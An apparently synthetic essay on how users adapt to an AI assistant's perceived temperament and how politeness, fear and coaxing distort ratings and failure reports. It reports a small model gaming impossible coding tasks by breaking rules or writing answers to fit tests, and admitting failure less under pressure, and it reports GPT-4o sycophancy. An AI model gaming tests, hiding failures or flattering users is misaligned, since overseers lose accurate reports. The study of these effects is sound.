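# How users adapt to an AI assistant's perceived temperament, and what this does to oversight

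## How an assistant's perceived temperament could affect oversight

People who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT tend to form an impression of its character, and may find it warm, touchy, superior, easily hurt or liable to report them. An assistant's *perceived temperament* is the stable character that a user attributes to it, whether or not the model has one. *Adaptation* is a change in what the user says or does because of that impression. Much adaptation is harmless, but it matters for AI safety because developers and employers learn how their systems behave from users' ratings, complaints, corrections and refusals to accept bad work. If users change these responses to suit the assistant, the people responsible for it will be misled about its behavior.

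Suppose a user asks an assistant to turn long meeting notes into a table of deadlines, and notices that two of the dates are wrong. But the reply was cheerful and apologised for running long, and the user feels that the assistant tried hard. So the user fixes the dates by hand, thanks the assistant and closes the window. The developer never hears about the errors, and a product team skimming the conversation would probably consider it a success.

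That ending would not stand out in a log. In the chats behind *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users who said thank you typically did so in their last message. Silence about errors is common too. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 62,557 of them as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The share falls to half when conversations with only one user message are excluded. Both figures include users who never noticed the error and users who noticed but said nothing. Only the second group could be sparing the assistant's feelings, so neither figure measures how often users do that. Researchers can separate the two groups with a *seeded error*, a known mistake they put in the output to measure how many users notice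 and report it.

### From manner to missing report

Perceived temperament can explain the unreported dates only if four things happen. The model's manner leads the user to see a temperament, that temperament makes the user feel fear or affection, the feeling changes what the user does, and the change removes or alters something the developer would otherwise have learned.

The link from cues to perceived temperament has the best evidence, and a few simple cues are enough for people to perceive a temperament. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, had 48 people work on a problem with a computer that displayed pre-written text. One version used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The other used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both versions gave the same information,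 but people perceived the first as dominant and the second as submissive.

A language model's manner can affect how people judge its other qualities. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants rated an agreeable chatbot as more empathetic than a non-agreeable one, but also as more intelligent, more conscientious and much more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33 on a short personality questionnaire). In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people saw an optimistic agent with a rational style of reasoning as the least risky, and a pessimistic agent with the same style as the most risky. These impressions give users a reason other than kindness to let an error pass. They may show *deference*, putting the assistant's judgement above their own without checking whether it deserves it.

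*Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) sorts social cues by strength. A face, a gaze, a gesture or a human-sounding voice is a primary cue, enough on its own to trigger a social response. Wording is a secondary cue, and warm, informal language works better than cold, formal language. A text-only assistant therefore has to convey its character through weak cues, though users encounter a great many of them over months of use.

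People can react differently to the same temperament. In the 1995 experiment, participants preferred the computer that matched their own dominance or submissiveness, and also rated it as more competent. A brusque assistant may please one employee and intimidate another. Affection can grow into *attachment*, used here in a non-clinical sense to mean an emotional bond that a user reports or shows towards an assistant. Users may also fear a sulky reply, worse work, being reported to an employer or the police, or some future retribution. There is little direct evidence on fear, and much of it comes from surveys about why people say "please".

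A user who has either feeling might *placate* the assistant by softening their words, praising it or apologising to avoid upsetting or provoking it. They might *coax* it with praise, pleading, rewards or threats to get better or more compliant output. Or they might *self-censor*, leaving out or changing what they would otherwise tell the assistant because they fear its reaction or where their words may end up.

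People can see a character in a machine without adapting their behaviour to it. In *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, 2026), 32 people took home Cozmo, a small robot that recognises faces and displays emotions, for three days. Afterwards they found it more human-like. They also did a task that measured how considerate they were towards a partner when choosing an item. Given two blue pens and a black one, for example, the considerate choice is blue because it leaves the partner a choice of colours. Participants were no more considerate towards Cozmo than before, perhaps because they doubted that a robot has any use for a pen. A second study used items of equal value to humans and robots. Considerate choices rose compared with earlier work, except in the condition that presented the robot as human-like.

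Even when users really are placating the assistant, the developer may not lose any information. A user who writes "Sorry to be a pain, but the third date is wrong" is apologizing, but still identifies the error.

### The signals at stake

An *oversight signal* is anything users supply that the people responsible for a system can use to learn how it behaves. Five kinds matter here, and different people depend on each.

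| Signal | Who uses it | How fear or affection could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Developers, to train models and decide on releases | The user marks generously or avoids the thumbs-down |
| Failure reports | Product and safety teams, to find and fix faults | The user lets the fault pass |
| Candid disclosure | Developers and employers who study conversations to learn what people use the system for | The user leaves out the awkward part |
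| Rejection of bad work | Employers and clients, who count on the user as a check | The user accepts the work or quietly repairs it |
| Consent to correction or withdrawal | Developers who want to retrain or retire a model | The user resists on the model's behalf |

Users' ratings influence the model most directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward in training. OpenAI also looked at votes, among other measures, when it tested the update on a small group of users. Those users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched the update on the basis of their response, although some expert testers felt that something was off. Three days after the launch, it began to withdraw the update because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with,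 flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The votes don't show whether those users liked being flattered or were reluctant to criticise an assistant they found likeable. The second possibility would be a case of *politeness bias*, which is how much higher a user rates an assistant when giving the rating to the assistant itself rather than to a third party.

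Votes are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers a nine-week sample from a chat tool for software developers, in which users voted on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. With so few votes, the results depend about as much on who votes as on how they vote.

Users also treat feedback channels differently. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for an unhelpful answer, but some looked for another channel when the answer was potentially harmful, especially if they saw the buttons as just a vote. Users also often stay silent for reasons unrelated to fear of the assistant or fondness for it. Inexperienced users in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often just abandoned the conversation. One had not known that feedback was possible, and another said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Researchers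 need to rule out these causes before attributing a missing report to the assistant's perceived temperament.

### Four motives that look alike

Users can send an assistant the same polite message for different reasons, and the transcript would look the same. Someone who writes "Sorry to bother you again, but could you please check the second date?" might write that way to everybody, think it wrong to be rude even to software, have heard that polite prompts get better answers, or want to avoid annoying the assistant.

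All four motives appear in what people have written about their own manners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prompted much discussion when he said that "please" and "thank you" cost the company tens of millions of dollars. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) mentions both habit and "futuristic caution" as reasons for such courtesy. Cambridge Blog's *Rudeness without reckoning* (2025) gives two motives for one person's politeness, since its writer does not want to become "a short-tempered tyrant" who then treats people the same way, but also reports that politeness seems to get better results. EnterpriseAM cites a December 2024 survey in which a minority said they were polite because they feared AI might one day hold them to account.

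Only hope of better output and fear of consequences make the adaptation *strategic*, meaning that the user wants to get something from it. Each motive has different implications for oversight. Someone who says please from habit may still click thumbs-down. Someone hoping for better output will probably drop the courtesies once they stop improving it. A frightened user will probably withhold criticism wherever the assistant might see it, but speak freely on an anonymous form.

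Researchers cannot tell from logs alone why a user insults an assistant or apologizes to it. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, make this point about insults, which may be hostile, playful or a way to vent frustration, and they recommend interviews and observation.

### Computers as social actors

Much of the theoretical case for expecting such effects rests on the claim that *computers are social actors* (CASA), meaning that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people who knew computers well judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained that social cues trigger the scripts people have for dealing with other people, and that people follow these scripts without asking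 whether they suit a machine.

Under CASA, people can respond socially to a computer without believing it is a person. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, contrasts this automatic response with anthropomorphism in the older sense, a conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics. If CASA is right, investigators will learn little by asking users whether they think the assistant has feelings, since a user who dismisses the idea may still soften their rating. CASA explains habit well but fear of consequences poorly, because fear seems to require at least a suspicion that the assistant could do something.

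The theory's founders acknowledged its limits. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, restate two conditions for it to apply. The machine must show enough social cues, and the person must see it as the source of the message rather than a channel for someone else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough. They also argue that, after decades of dealing with talking devices, people have learned scripts specific to machines and apply them as automatically as the scripts they use with other people. For example, a user might thank an assistant, interrupt it and never ask how it is, all without thinking.

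Heyselaar goes further and suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people become familiar with it. Her evidence is a failed replication of the original politeness experiment on a desktop computer. She acknowledges that her participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the computers shared data. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect does apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers.

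The best data on whether users' responses to an assistant fade with familiarity are mixed. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) gave 1,684 people a series of text tasks with a conversational AI. Participants became less polite as they worked. Their politeness fell faster than in a benchmark set of human conversations, though it rose briefly when a new task began. A human-like face next to the text slowed the decline. But after adjustment for other differences, people who used AI daily were slightly more polite, which doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity weakens the response.

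It seems clear that people are less social with machines than with each other. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), 130 students discussed which items would help them survive in a desert. Every student got replies from the same scripts, but half believed that a person in the next room was writing them. Those students made an average of 11.9 remarks that dealt with the relationship (compliments, commands, concessions, sarcasm), compared with 2.8 among students who knew it was a computer. When the scripts were bossy, assertive students turned hostile if they thought they were talking to a person, but stayed calm if they knew it was a computer. This is a problem for the fear explanation in particular, because people showed so little social reaction to a domineering manner when they knew it came from a computer.

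The students were dealing with a crude program, but the gap persists with newer chatbots. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models, and the ones to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite earlier work in which users softened their language for human partners and were more direct with AI. Open deference is also rare. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found that the user's tone was deferential in 0.4% of 250,000 conversations.

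People's manners differ between chatbots and other people, but they echo the style of both about equally. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely than usual speakers are to use a type of word when their partner has just used it. For small words such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT users scored 0.035, and speakers in two collections of human conversation scored between 0.020 and 0.036. CASA predicts this sort of unconscious response, though echoing a chatbot's pronouns is very different from hiding its mistakes.

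### Predictions that run the other way

Fear and affection might improve oversight, although everything so far assumes that they damage it. People who are fond of an assistant may want it to get better and so report what it gets wrong. A designer can build on this. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe a redesign of Clippy, the paperclip helper in Microsoft Office. The new version asked whether its suggestion had helped, and if the user clicked no, it displayed an angry outburst and proposed complaining to Microsoft. Users could then side with the character by reporting the failure.

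People can enjoy using a chatbot and still check its work. Of the 153 frequent chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 80.4% agreed that they enjoyed using chatbots and 73.9% that they corrected them, so at least 54% must have agreed with both. These are self-reports, and people overstate their diligence. The overlap also doesn't show that the users who like chatbots most check them most, which would have to be true for the optimistic prediction to hold.

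Fear of an assistant could make people watch it more closely. An employee who suspects that an assistant is devious, or that it might report them, has good reason to verify its work, keep copies and warn colleagues. The same employee may stay polite in the chat and complain to the IT department instead, and a study that counted only thumbs-down ratings would miss that complaint.

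## Finding out how often users adapt their manner to an assistant

Surveys of users and analyses of their conversations give very different answers about how people treat an assistant. Surveys often find that a majority of users say they are polite to AI. When Stanford researchers had a model label the tone of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, it labeled only about 6% as polite or deferential. Neither result measures adaptation, because someone who says "please" to ChatGPT may say it to everyone else too.

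### Asking people

Moore (2026) reported in November, in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, that some people also apologise. KnowTechie describes a mid-2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. In 2026 Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI, and the Miami Herald published another figure from that poll. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* covers a survey that its publisher, Future, ran in December 2024 with 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK.

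| Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US office workers who use AI (Miami Herald) | They use "please" and "thank you" with AI | 86% |
| UK AI users (TechRadar) | They are always polite to it | 71% |
| Britons (Moore) | They say please or thank you | 70% |
| US AI users (TechRadar) | They are always polite to it | 67% |
| AI users in 17 countries (KnowTechie) | They regularly say please or thank you | 43% |
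| US office workers who use AI (Talker Research) | They say both every single time | 27% |

The 86% and the 27% come from the same office workers. A headline about polite users means little unless readers know whether the question was about "ever", "usually" or "always".

Future's survey also measured how many people are polite to AI out of fear, and people quote the result as either 12% or 18%. Both figures are correct, but for different groups. Among American AI users who were polite to AI, 18% said they were polite in case of an uprising. Those polite users made up 67% of American AI users, so the share of all American AI users is 12%. The British figures (17% of 71%) also come to 12%. TechRadar reports the 12% as a share of "respondents", but only about half of the people surveyed used AI, so the share of everyone surveyed is about 6%, or some 60 people.

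Those 60 people may not have been afraid. In both countries, the share who were polite because it is nice and the share who feared an uprising add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently had to pick one of the two. If so, the poll had no option for people who are polite to get better answers, and it counted anyone who picked the uprising as a joke as frightened. In the 2026 office-worker poll, some people gave reasons that Talker Research calls "survival humor". Others wrote that "please" gets a more correct response, or that rudeness to a robot might carry over to the rest of their lives.

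People can also believe that a machine will judge them but be polite for other reasons, so the share who hold this belief is a poor measure of how many are polite out of fear. In June 2024 Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans about their manners towards AI, Alexa and similar services. Some 39% thought that past behaviour towards such machines would one day be taken into account. But when the pollster asked polite respondents for their reasons, 68% said "it's just my way" and 29% said that everyone deserves manners, human or not.

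### Reading what they typed

Another figure from November 2026, that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, comes from chat logs, although NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* calls it a survey result. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, the analytics company Searchable studied 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, volunteered by users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000. People who volunteer their chat logs may well be unusual, though it isn't obvious whether they would swear more or less than others.

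Most of this abuse seems to be complaints about what the assistant did. According to a Taiwanese report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. An insulting message can still report an error, as in "no, you idiot, the *third* date".

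The reports disagree about how often the chatbot resolved complaints with and without swearing. 24 Канал says that it resolved 31% of complaints with swearing and left 35% unfixed, while for calm complaints it resolved 41% and left 24% unfixed. 葉 says that it resolved 24% of complaints with insults and 35% of those without. 葉's figures look like the unfixed shares, swapped and mislabelled, so 24 Канал's resolution rates are probably right. People may swear most at the problems that are hardest to fix, so these rates don't show that swearing makes a chatbot perform worse.

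Survey figures on swearing fall both above and below Searchable's third. Williams's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by the company Tidio in which most people admitted to having sworn at a chatbot at least once. Many of them were thinking of customer-service bots they had used for things like billing problems. In the June 2024 poll, which asked people to choose a description of their general approach, only 7% picked "sometimes impolite".

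### How the Stanford study labelled tone

The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, covers far more ordinary use. Anthropic drew the conversations at random from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026, excluding its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It then removed the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies, which may have removed some of the nastier messages.

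The Stanford team wrote a question about the user's tone and five possible answers. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, used a model to read each transcript and pick an answer, then grouped the results into clusters. The team never saw the conversations, only the size and description of each cluster and tables showing how the tone labels overlapped with other labels, such as the stakes of the task.

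| Label | Definition given to the model | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgment of the AI's output | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
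| Deferential | So polite, apologetic or hedged that users subordinate their own authority | 0.4% |

The weak point is how the team checked the labels. For each question, the team labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, by hand and compared the results with Claude Haiku 4.5's labels. At first they agreed 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the questions until agreement on the same conversations reached 100%. This shows that the questions can be worded to fit ten examples, but it is little evidence that they would work on others. Even if the ten conversations had been new, a classifier that is right 74% of the time would label all ten correctly about once in twenty tries.

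Rare labels are less reliable. If 0.4% of WildChat conversations are deferential, a random sample of ten will contain none 96% of the time, so the team probably never checked that label against a real case. And if the model mislabeled one in a hundred blunt conversations as deferential, those mistakes alone would make up 0.8% of all conversations, twice the reported share. The 0.4% is best read as "very few". The 81.5% figure for blunt conversations is more reliable, since it would take a great many errors to make a mostly polite population look mostly blunt.

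The tone labels also don't separate users well. The team measured how evenly a set of labels divides conversations with *normalised entropy*, H / log K, where H is the entropy of the shares and K is the number of labels. It is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if every conversation gets the same one. On 10,000 WildChat conversations, the four sets of labels that the paper highlights scored between 0.75 and 0.80. The tone shares from Claude.ai give a score of about 0.40, because 81.5% of the conversations are labelled "blunt". People in that group could still differ greatly in how they treat the assistant.

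The blunt category could also include users who are placating the assistant. A user who spots a wrong date, decides not to make a fuss and types "now do the next page" would be classed as blunt. The deferential share therefore isn't an upper limit on how many users hold back criticism.

### Why the numbers disagree

Much of the gap arises because surveys count people, while the Stanford study counts conversations. If every user were polite in a random 6% of conversations, then after 30 conversations 1 − 0.94³⁰ of users, or 84%, would have been polite at least once. That is close to the 86% of office workers who use "please" and "thank you". Similarly, if each user were rude in a random 0.9% of conversations, then after 45 conversations 1 − 0.991⁴⁵ of users, or 33%, would have been rude at least once, which is Searchable's figure for a year.

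The match is partly luck. Real users differ in how often they are polite, and because the same people tend to be polite repeatedly, fewer people would ever say "please" than this formula predicts. But it shows that 84% of users can be polite at some point while only 6% of conversations are polite, even if everyone answered the survey truthfully.

The answer "every single time" is harder to explain. If 27% of users were polite in every conversation, at least 27% of conversations should be polite, unless those users use AI less than others do. For the share to be only 6%, everyone else would need to have almost six times as many conversations per person. For the 67% of American users who told Future that they are always polite, it would take about thirty times as many, so the gap must have causes besides differences in how often people use AI.

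One is surely that people describe their own manners flatteringly. They may also be thinking of how they open a conversation and forgetting the curt messages that come later. The classifier could have the opposite effect. It gave each conversation a single label, and its instructions set no threshold, so a user who began with "could you please" and then gave eleven bare commands might be labeled polite or blunt.

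The populations also differ. Talker Research recruited its 2024 respondents from people who take online surveys for small rewards, and it did not weight the results. Claude.ai's users come from all over the world, while most of these polls covered one or two rich countries. Some polls included voice assistants, and people may be politer out loud. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 25 students used ChatGPT by text and by voice. The students used more politeness markers when speaking, and also rated the AI as more conscious, but these results are only suggestive because the sample was small and came from one university.

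Logs are a better guide than surveys to how often users are polite in ordinary chats, because they don't depend on users' memory or vanity. Surveys are still needed to learn why users are polite, but the questions about motives must be worded properly.

### Politeness wears off within a session

A single label per conversation also hides change over time. Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness declined among their 1,684 participants, so a study of only first messages would make users seem politer than a study of tenth messages. Mehta and colleagues point out that the experiment ran between May and July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so people may behave differently with current assistants.

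The decline fits habit better than fear. People's habits of courtesy may slip when they get absorbed in a task, whereas a user who worries about offending the assistant has as much reason to be careful at message twenty as at message one. (Unless nothing bad has happened by then, in which case the worry might fade too.)

The human-like face that slowed the decline is some evidence that an assistant's presentation affects manners, but a face makes a machine seem more human without making it seem touchy or kind. A study by Bonfert and colleagues, summarised by Mehta and colleagues, is closer to temperament. When voice assistants graciously corrected users' manners, users became more polite, though some who felt morally judged resisted. But the users may simply have been following a hint about how to speak.

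### Separating adaptation from manners

Comparing the logs of different assistants won't establish whether users adapt their manner to an assistant's temperament, because people choose which assistant to use and companies change the rules. On 12 November 2026, for example, Anthropic began to enforce a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", and according to NEWStalk 870 users can lose access for breaking it. If Claude's users now become politer than ChatGPT's, the reason may be fear of losing their accounts rather than Claude's character. Both the Stanford and the Searchable data end before the ban took effect, so they could serve as a baseline for measuring the ban's effect, but not the effect of temperament.

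To find out how often users adapt to an assistant's manner, a researcher has to change that manner at random and keep everything else the same. *Mind the Style* (2026) distinguishes how accurate a chatbot's information is from how the chatbot communicates it. One model could write the substance of each reply, and a second could rewrite it in the assigned persona: plain, warm, superior or easily hurt. Judges who don't know the purpose of the study should then check that the facts, length and any mistakes are the same in every version.

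That keeps the assistant's real competence fixed, but not how competent it seems. Participants in *Robots with Attitudes* thought the agreeable chatbot was more intelligent as well as kinder. The researcher should therefore ask participants afterwards how capable they found each persona. The researcher should also ask whether they noticed its temperament, because someone who never noticed that the assistant was touchy cannot have been adapting to its touchiness.

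Each participant should use every persona, on tasks of similar difficulty. This is what removes ordinary manners from the result. Suppose Ana softens eight messages out of ten with the plain assistant and eight out of ten with the touchy one, while Ben softens one out of ten with the plain assistant and four with the touchy one. Ana is far politer, but only Ben has adapted. In a survey Ana would count as polite and Ben probably wouldn't, so the survey would point to the wrong person. The measure of adaptation is the difference within each person:

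adaptation = softening with the touchy persona − softening with the plain persona

The researcher must randomize the order of the personas, because politeness falls over a session and the last persona would otherwise get the least polite messages. A gap of a day or more between personas would also help. Participants who meet several personas may guess what the study is about. The researcher can check for this by comparing only the first persona each participant met, although this means comparing different people.

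Imitation can also be mistaken for placating. People echo the style of whoever they are talking to, so a user might use warm words with a warm assistant while feeling nothing towards it. To separate the two, researchers could compare a warm persona with an easily hurt one, both written with equally courteous wording. Users who are only echoing should be about as polite to both, while users who are placating should soften their criticism more for the one that seems easily hurt.

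Questions about motive should come last, on a form that is clearly separate from the assistant. The first of these should be open-ended, since a list can suggest motives to participants. Participants can then rate habit, principle, hope of better output, fear of consequences and "I was joking" separately, because they may have more than one motive. People don't always know their own motives, so the researcher can also test them directly by telling a random half of the participants, truthfully, that the assistant will keep no memory of the conversation. This should make those who fear a grudge less careful and make no difference to those who are polite from habit.

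If such a study relied on labels as rare as the Stanford ones, it would need roughly 5,800 conversations with each persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of deferential conversations from 0.4% to 0.8%. Counting softened phrases in each message would require far fewer conversations and would also detect small changes that a label for the whole conversation misses.

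## Telling whether coaxing a model works, and what it hides

Some users change their tone because they expect it to get better answers. If they believe the right tone fixes a bad answer, they have a reason to keep rephrasing instead of reporting the fault.

### What users try, and why

Coaxing takes many forms, and each makes most sense if the model has a particular kind of character.

| Tactic | Example | Character it assumes |
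|---|---|---|
| Praise | "You're brilliant at this" | Works harder when appreciated |
| Pleading | "Please, I'm desperate" | Compassionate |
| Invented stakes | "I'll lose my job if this is wrong" | Conscientious, but only when it matters |
| Promised tip | "I'll tip you $200" | Self-interested |
| Threat | "Get this right or I'll delete you" | Fearful |
| Apology | "Sorry to ask again" | Easily annoyed |

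Users can also coax without believing any of this. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the researcher Nathan Bos gives mechanical reasons for courtesy. "Please" shows that a request follows, and polite wording may steer the model towards the more courteous, and probably more credible, parts of its training data.

Treating a model like a person can stop users from doing something that works. AI2050's *Community Perspective* describes a 2023 study in which ten people tried to build a chatbot on GPT-3. The researchers told them that repeating an instruction, such as "be succinct", made the model more likely to follow it. The participants were still reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt "impolite".

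Many users change how they think about a model. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), long-term users switched between treating a model as a tool and as a person, depending on which risk they wanted to reduce, and this helped them keep relying on it. Some Reddit users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought ChatGPT had become sycophantic in response to users' collective expectations, and that users shared responsibility for stating clearly what they wanted.

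Users may be growing less polite in their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* compares 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, and the later ones contain fewer politeness markers. They also leave the requested action unstated more often, which suggests that users increasingly trust the model to work out what they want.

### Tests of tone

Mehta and colleagues ran the broadest test, sending 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish to five models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Some prompts were bare commands, and the others were friendly, apologetic, challenging or condescending. Each model received every prompt at the start of a conversation, after a polite exchange and after a rude one, which produced 22,500 replies.

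The paper's detailed results don't support its headline claim, that polite prompts improve replies by up to 11%, as general advice. Tone made no statistically significant difference in English or Hindi. In English, bare commands scored highest when averaged over the five models, at 0.628 out of 1, compared with 0.595 for friendly prompts and 0.598 for apologetic ones. Tone did matter in Spanish, where challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones.

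The tone of the earlier conversation had more effect in English. Llama 3 scored 10.6% higher after a polite exchange than after a rude one, which may be where the 11% comes from. Across all five models, the gap was small (0.030 points) but statistically significant.

These scores average eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability and toxicity, none of which checks facts. A table of deadlines with two wrong dates could score as well as a correct one.

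*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) measured accuracy directly by putting 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out", a difference of two questions. The significance test compared repeated runs on the same 50 questions, so it shows that the gap would probably recur on those questions but is weak evidence about others. If only two questions changed, both would favor the same tone half the time by chance. ChatGPT also wrote the questions and the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

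In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, each 100 times beginning with "Please answer" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer". They counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90 times and at least 51 times. Only one of these six comparisons showed a significant difference. With "please", GPT-4o mini got 6.6 percentage points more of the questions right at least 51 times. For GPT-4o, the difference was 4 points in the other direction. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer had a larger effect, lowering the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time by 8.6 points.

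Expressing emotion does little to improve accuracy either. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes were small. On school maths problems, the largest change in any of four models was 1.8 points. Stronger wording ("I am extremely afraid") made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

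The belief that coaxing works draws heavily on older research. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2023 paper introducing a method called EmotionPrompt reported that emotional sentences improved benchmark results. In 2024 Yin and colleagues found that very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. But Dobariya and Kumar report that GPT-4 scored 76.47% with Yin and colleagues' rudest prompt and 75.82% with their politest. Scientific American also mentions a Google DeepMind finding that "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" helped models with school maths. The second half of that prompt is advice on method, so the improvement may not have come from kindness.

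### Effects on what the model admits

Emotional language could affect a model's behavior even if it barely changes accuracy. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and that they may therefore develop internal machinery that emulates emotions.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, tested how different messages affected a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The model received coding tasks that were impossible to complete under the stated rules, followed by one of eight messages. It used words such as "impossible" or "cannot" in 7 of 20 runs after a calm message, in 2 after a threat that the project would be cut, and in none after a message that senior leaders were watching. It also passed all the visible tests in 10 runs after the message about senior leaders, compared with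 1 after the calm message. It can only have passed them by breaking the rules or writing answers to fit the tests.

The messages differed in more than emotion, however. The calm one said that the task could not be solved honestly, and the threatening one mentioned that nobody was checking the hidden tests. The model talked about shortcuts most often, in 11 of 20 runs, after a message that openly allowed them. With only 20 runs per message, the drop from 7 to 2 could also be luck. But if larger models behave the same way, users who invent high stakes will see fewer admissions of failure and may think the model has improved.

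Users could also mistake a longer reply for a better one. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations with a cooking assistant. Replies to engaged, inquisitive users were up to 90% longer than replies to terse users and contained up to 38% more pieces of information. Engaged users also ask more questions, so courtesy can't explain the whole difference, and these figures don't measure whether the extra information was correct.

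### Small averages, large swings

Tone can change a model's answers to particular questions even when its average effect is near zero. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy with "please" and with "I order you" differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Chance could produce a gap of around 20 points somewhere among the 198 questions, but not a gap of 60.

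These swings largely cancel out. The ten largest differences in one direction add up to about 3.2 questions' worth of correct answers, and the ten largest in the other direction add up to about 4.0, so the net effect of all twenty is less than one question out of 198, or 0.4 percentage points.

Nobody knows why those particular questions are so sensitive. One plausible explanation is that the model is nearly undecided between two options, so any small change in wording can tip it, about as often towards the wrong answer as the right one. If so, the politeness of the wording needn't matter. USC Viterbi's *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024) describes tests in which researchers added "Thank you", "Howdy!" or just extra spaces, which have no tone, to a prompt, and found that subtle variations can significantly change a model's answers. In the maths test by Zhao and colleagues,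 paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points, more than four times the largest effect of putting an emotional sentence in front of it.

Someone who believes in coaxing could reply that the skill is in picking the right tone for each question, and there is some support for this. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and it generally did better than the average fixed emotion. But the program learned from many questions with known answers, each of which the researchers had tried with all six emotions. An ordinary user has no such record to learn from.

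Users see individual answers. A user who happens to ask a question on which "please" makes a 61-point difference will get strong, real evidence that "please" works, and will then use it on questions where it does nothing or makes the answers worse.

### How retrying hides failures

Retrying can create the same belief even when tone has no effect on any question. Suppose Dana often asks an assistant to turn meeting notes into a table of deadlines, and it gets the table right 40% of the time, whatever her tone. She starts with a plain request. If the table is wrong, she tries again with praise, and if that fails too, she says that her job depends on it. If the three tries are independent, at least one will succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Dana comes to believe that the assistant "responds to encouragement", although 60% of its attempts fail.

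Over 1,000 such tasks, she would get these results on average:

| Attempt | Tries | Correct tables | Wrong tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Praise | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Invented stakes | 360 | 144 | 216 |
| Total | 1,960 | 784 | 1,176 |

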